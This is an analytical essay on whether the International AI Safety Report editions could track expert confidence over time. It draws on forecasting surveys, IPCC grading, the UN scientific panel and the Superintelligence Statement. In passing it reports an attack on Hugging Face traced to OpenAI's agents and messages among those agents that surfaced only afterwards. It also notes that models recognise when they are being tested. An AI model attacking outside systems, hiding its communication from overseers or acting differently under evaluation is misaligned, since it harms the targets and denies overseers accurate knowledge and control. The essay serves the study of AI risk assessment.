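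The same survey asked when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050. That is close to the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the similar dates don't show that opinion stayed the same. The 2023 survey, by AI Impacts, asked when machines could do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people. The institute's definition allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, but required a system that customers could buy.

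### Forecasts of harm

In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about harm, which are closer to the subject of the AI series (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

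The estimates were much lower for an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. Experts may therefore disagree about risk partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Their estimates also depend heavily on the size of the harm, which an edition leaves out when it reports only that "some experts" expect severe harm.

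*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The study covered 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The 2026 Report names expectations about AI's capabilities as one of the main sources of the dispute over jobs, but the study suggests that economists who expected the same AI capabilities would still disagree about much of their effect on the economy.

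### How closely the surveys match the reports

None of these questions matches a claim in the AI series closely enough to show whether agreement on that claim grew. For loss of control, the closest is the AI Impacts question about human inability to control AI, which has no time limit and counts only outcomes about as bad as extinction. If a country regained control of its AI systems after an extremely costly year, that would meet the 2026 chapter's definition but would not count in the survey.

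The panel's question about a major harm event has the opposite problem of being too broad. Participants most often expected such an event to come from critical infrastructure errors or cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The result therefore gives no separate estimate for biological weapons. The nearest question on safeguards is from 2023, when 61% of AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Knowing those reasons might help developers give a guarantee, but would not itself provide one.

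The dates do not match well either. The panel began after the 2025 Report came out, so neither series of surveys can show how opinion changed between May 2024 and January 2025. The same people were asked about AI's importance before and after the 2026 Report, but that question is not about risk.

The surveys support the editions' general picture of deep disagreement about the future, but they can't show whether disagreement over a particular risk grew or shrank between editions. The panel's forecasts of harm may also be out of date, because the survey closed on 10 June 2026, five weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack later traced to OpenAI's agents.

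## Whether the series can become a cumulative record

Outside surveys can't show whether experts have become surer about a particular risk, so anyone who wants to know depends on the series itself. The editions could provide an answer if they became a cumulative record, in which writers judge the same claim again on the same scale and a change in wording shows a change in confidence. The argument that they can do so has five premises:

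1. Each edition judges the same claims again.
2. The writers grade those claims on a fixed scale.
3. What the claims are about stays stable enough to compare.
4. Evidence accumulates in public.
5. The institution lasts, and governments and scientists accept it.

Each premise is only partly true today. Repeating and grading claims would require little more than a decision by Bengio, who has final say over the content. The writers can also make many, but not all, claims about a changing technology comparable from one report to the next. Secret evidence and uncertain political support are bigger obstacles because the writers can't remove them.

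### The same claims on a fixed scale

The editions already return to about a dozen claims, but the writers reword them each time. The next edition could include an annex of 20 numbered claims, which the writers would have to reassess in every later edition with the wording unchanged. Bengio could add this annex without any government's approval. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also shown that repeating questions is practical in this field.

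A list of claims fixed at the start may leave out what turns out to matter, but writers can add new claims later. In May 2024 few people would have included models' ability to recognise when they are being tested, yet by 2026 it was among the most important findings. The comparison fails only if writers reword old claims or drop them without notice, and they could avoid this by giving each retired claim a final grade and a sentence of explanation.

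Anchoring is harder to prevent, since an annex would show last year's grade next to the space for the new one. Writers could record private estimates before any discussion, as the IPCC recommends, and new team members could grade first.

The series could use the IPCC's grades of evidence and agreement as its scale. Readers would then notice when a claim moved up, which is hard to see in ordinary prose. In a field this young, most claims about future risks would start at "limited evidence, low agreement", which looks uninformative, but later editions could show which claims had risen from there. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published with the 2026 Report, Bengio described a number of concerns as "only theoretical until this year". With a scale, he could have listed those concerns and shown how much the evidence grade for each had changed.

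Grades can also look more exact than the judgement behind them, and a team new to grading would probably be inconsistent at first. A change from "limited" to "medium" between the first two graded editions would mean little unless the writers explained what had changed.

### New systems and one planet

Each International AI Safety Report assesses the systems companies have released since the last edition, whereas the climate panel studied the same planet throughout. The claim that "current systems cannot do this" therefore refers to different systems every year, even if the wording stays the same. A sceptic could conclude that a cumulative record of AI is impossible.

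One reply is to tie each claim to something that does not change, such as a capability level or a method. For example, "A model that beats most virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures substantially helps novices" is about a capability level, and "Training a model to refuse dangerous requests cannot reliably prevent misuse" is about a method. The finding that no known method can guarantee safety already has roughly this form.

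But the usual measures of capability quickly stop being useful, because a test can't separate a very capable model from a better one once both get nearly everything right. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives several examples. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

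This matters less for a fixed level than for a ranking, because the writers need to know only whether a system is above the level. They can set a higher level once most systems have passed the old one. Memorised answers are a worse problem, because a model that saw the test questions during training may reach the level without having the ability it is meant to indicate.

A scientific body can learn whether it tends to be wrong by checking its old claims, so claims about the systems of 2024 will still be useful in 2028, even if many readers no longer care what those systems could do. If people later found ways to do serious damage with systems that experts had judged harmless, readers would have reason to trust the next reassurance less. This kind of check is possible with open-weight models, since anyone who has kept a copy can test it again, but outsiders lose access to closed models when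 companies withdraw them.

Fixing a level doesn't help with claims about society as a whole. For example, whether AI gives attackers an advantage over defenders depends on all the systems and defences in use at the time. The reports could instead specify a place and a date for such claims, such as whether AI will have reduced total employment in the United States by 2030.

### An illustration: loss of control as a graded claim

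For example, the finding on present systems could become a numbered claim, LC-1: "AI systems in this band lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control." Loss of control is meant as the 2025 Report defines it, with no clear path to regaining control. The bands group systems by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time. The grades are inferred from the published wording, since Bengio and his colleagues never assigned any.

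| Band | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: under 1 hour | Limited evidence, high agreement | Medium evidence, high agreement | Not judged separately |
| B: 1 to 8 hours | No such systems | No such systems | Medium evidence, agreement not stated |
| C: over 8 hours | No such systems | No such systems | No such systems |

The agreement grades are fairly easy to assign. "Broad consensus" in the first two editions becomes "high", and the 2026 Report doesn't mention experts' agreement on this point. The evidence grades require more judgement. The Interim Report relied mainly on what experts thought, which suggests limited evidence. By January 2025 outside evaluators had tested OpenAI's o1 for scheming. In 2026 there were many more tests, but models regularly recognised that they were being tested, so a grader could probably justify "medium" at most, and another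 might choose "limited".

The verdict on "current systems" is two claims, because the first two editions judged systems in band A and the 2026 Report judged the more capable systems in band B. The 2026 finding is therefore a new and bolder claim. It also supports the earlier one, because if systems in band B lack the capabilities, weaker systems presumably do too.

The July 2026 incidents probably involved systems in band C. In 2025 the leading systems could do tasks of over two hours at a 50% success rate and about half an hour at 80%, a ratio of at least four. By April 2026 the length at 80% was three hours. If the ratio stayed the same, the length at 50% was:

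3 hours × 4 = 12 hours or more

The incidents would then not change the grades for A and B. The next edition would have to assess band C from scratch, with the incidents as part of the evidence.

A second claim, LC-2, could be about the future, such as "AI systems will cause a loss of control before 2035." The entry for all three editions would be "limited evidence, low agreement," with no probability, as under the IPCC's rules. Even these entries would be approximate, because no edition names a year.

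The bands are crude because the length of a software task is a poor guide to how persuasive a system is, how it tends to behave when unobserved, or what people connect it to. The United Nations panel argues that evaluators should judge the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. A full entry would therefore also have to specify whether the system had internet access and safeguards, which OpenAI had removed for the test in July.

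Grades assigned in 2026 to a text from 2024 also suffer from hindsight. Mindermann and Privitera, who led the writing, would be the best people to fill in the early columns. They could record what they meant at the time, which would give the series a more trustworthy starting point than an outsider's reconstruction.

### Evidence that companies and governments keep

An evidence grade can reflect only the evidence the writers have seen. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. A grade could therefore rise because a company published old results, or stay low while the company's staff knew the answer. For example, the public learned of the messages among OpenAI's agents only after the attack on Hugging Face.

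Governments also keep some information about AI models secret. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, so much of what they learn may never reach the scientific literature. The UN panel can't fill this gap, because its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

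One response is to let trusted experts see confidential evidence and publish only their grades. Tanner and colleagues report that some policy specialists in a July 2026 discussion wanted to distinguish between what AI companies should publish and what they should show only to institutions and evaluators. Grades based on confidential evidence would be better informed, but readers couldn't check them and would have to trust the graders. The record would also lose much of the "traceable account" that the IPCC requires.

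Some secrecy also makes the evidence better. Evaluators increasingly keep their test questions private so that models can't memorise the answers. Outsiders therefore often can't fully examine the most reliable test results. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing each test once they stop using it.

But public evidence is growing. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run databases of AI incidents, and the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. Users of AI can also supply evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 but 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced AI models to look for them. These figures, from the organisation that had to fix the bugs, are good evidence of what AI can do in cybersecurity, but no comparable source exists for biological weapons.

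The writers could also print where the evidence came from next to its grade, for example "medium evidence, mostly from developers". Readers would then know how much of the record depended on companies assessing their own products.

### The United States in 2026

Acceptance became less certain in February 2026, when Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the 2026 Report but declined to sign the final one. It had backed the 2025 Report. The reason for the change is unclear. The US government may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments generally, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a month earlier.

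The refusal had little direct effect on the text. The rules don't require any government's signature, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists writers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The refusal also isn't evidence that American scientists rejected any of the findings.

The loss is more serious for a long-running record. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and most of the leading developers. If its government stays away, the series will have less influence in the country that has the most important evidence. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

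The United States still took part, at working level, in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues.

China backed the 2026 Report, but it is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the discussion said that the series' three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If that is right, the reports have had some influence even where governments disagree about who should lead.

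### The UN panel and its preliminary report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They include two scientists from the United States and two from China, all serving in a personal capacity. They wrote their preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online.

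The panel has no graded scale either. Its members call the report a "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The text doesn't show which points some members rejected.

The closest the United Nations panel comes to grading its confidence is a list of subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include AI's effects on jobs, productivity and the environment, and the malicious use of biology and chemistry by non-state groups. On biology, the panel writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. This separates AI's abilities from the danger they pose more clearly than the summaries of the AI Safety Reports do.

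The list doesn't include loss of control, but the panel states that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage this adequately. The panel doesn't state how large the risk was to begin with. Its wording sounds firmer than the 2026 Report's, but the two can't be compared because the panel describes a trend and the Report describes what systems were able to do.

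In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for smoothing over disagreement that its mandate requires it to document. They ask for calibrated language, a stated threshold for consensus, and an account of how the panel handles minority views. They also object that the panel warns about companies assessing themselves but bases many of its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

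The criticism about disagreement is fair, because readers can see from the list of evidence gaps where the panel lacks confidence, but not whether its members disagreed or were all unsure. But three months was a short time to agree on a grading system, and the panel could still adopt one for its next annual report.

Bengio's role in both bodies could help build a cumulative record, since he could propose the same numbered claims and the same scale to both. But agreement between them would then count for less. The panel already cites the 2026 Report several times, including for the evidence dilemma. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They want the panel to explain how it chose its priorities, though they don't question anyone's integrity.

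Neither the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nor the Global Dialogue has a secure future. The panel members' terms end in early 2029, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more meeting of the Dialogue, according to Tanner and colleagues. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform that meeting, in New York in May 2027. A month later, Geneva is due to host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Both main editions of the AI Safety Report came out shortly before one of these summits, so June 2027 would be a natural date for a third.

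### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

Many people have proposed an IPCC for AI, and they disagree most about how much power governments should have over it. During the negotiations on the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, to give it guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

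Governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved line by line, as they do at the IPCC, but they can also use that approval to weaken or delay it. Tucker and colleagues call this approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, and complain that nobody has made clear whether the UN panel faces anything similar.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal to let a council add footnotes was a compromise between the two. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also proposed that smaller working groups publish twice a year, and whenever a subject became urgent, to keep up with the technology. These groups could release a draft once they had approved it themselves, and a final version after consulting the main committee of experts.

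Speed is the clearest reason not to copy the IPCC exactly. Its assessment cycles take six to seven years. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months. Over a six-year cycle it would grow by a factor of:

2^(72 ÷ 7) ≈ 1,250

On a longer cycle, each assessment would describe systems that nobody used any more. An annual cycle mostly avoids this, but leaves reviewers less time to find mistakes.

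The UN panel describes itself as the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI science regularly. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the same issues, but both have much wider missions.

Others fear that governments will use the search for consensus as a reason to delay. At the launch of the UN panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They argue that limits must come early because researchers can't reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that even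 a 10% chance of extinction would justify those limits. On that view, governments don't need to wait until most experts consider catastrophe likely.

Governments could still act early if the reports graded their evidence. The grades would show how good the evidence is, not how good it has to be before governments act. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate. Officials who want to delay can already quote phrases such as "remains unclear". They could also quote a grade of "limited evidence", but grading would at least commit the writers to reporting when the evidence improves.

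### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would give scientific consensus a much more direct role. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build such AI safely and keep it controllable, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

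The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released the Statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Bengio, Hinton and Russell were among the first to sign it, and it now has more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's own poll agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

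Most of the early argument was about how anyone could carry out such a ban. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the main exchanges. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, thought enforcement would require a global organisation with dangerous powers. He also objected to a ban "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how the research needed for the proof would continue. Supporters replied that people can agree on an aim before they have worked out the details. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners against child labour had not first defined "child" or "labour".

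Tegmark's comparison works for the aim of the ban but less well for the condition that would end it. Someone has to decide whether scientists have reached a broad consensus, and the Statement does not define who counts as a scientist, how many must agree, or which body would announce the result. Without such rules, supporters of AI development could declare the condition met after one favourable survey, while opponents could cite a few dissenters indefinitely as proof that it had not been met.

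Russell read the Statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Scher and colleagues, by contrast, drafted an international agreement to enforce a halt that could last decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit slightly below what some well-known 2025 models used. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include consensus that the methods for controlling superintelligence work, and a research field that has been solving related problems for years.

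### What the record would have to show

To track whether the Statement's condition is met, a record would need a separate claim about safety, such as SI-1: "Method M keeps superintelligent AI under human control." Firmer agreement that AI is dangerous would not meet the condition, since experts can agree on danger without agreeing that anything is safe. The safety claim would have to name a method, because governments could not use a general consensus that superintelligence "can be safe" to decide which projects to allow.

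The claim would then need "high agreement" within a group defined in advance. The series has never counted its contributors' views, but it would have to here. The group should include people who don't work for AI companies, and the writers should publish the numbers so that readers can tell 60% support from 95%.

The hardest part would be getting evidence. While a ban is in force, nobody can test a method on superintelligence, so researchers would have to test it on weaker systems and argue that the results carry over. That argument is open to doubt because Scher and colleagues expect the most difficult problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people might not get a second chance. Even a method that succeeded on every system in bands A, B and C could therefore have only limited evidence for SI-1.

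Researchers could narrow the gap by recording, before they test each more capable system, how they expect the method to perform and where it might fail. If their predictions held over several steps, the case for the next step would be stronger than one based on past success alone. But a ban would also limit how far these steps could go. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would bar developers from training more capable general-purpose systems at all, so the evidence would have to come mostly from existing AI and from theory.

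The blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists can estimate the risk, but whether the acceptable level is 1% or one in a million is a political question outside the series' mandate. Governments would have to set that level before the writers could judge whether a method met it.

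Bengio signed the Statement, and under the present rules he would decide the wording of any finding that could end the ban. A negative finding would look biased to people who want to build superintelligence, however careful the work behind it. Both sides would find the result easier to accept if separate graders each published a judgement before discussing the claim as a group.
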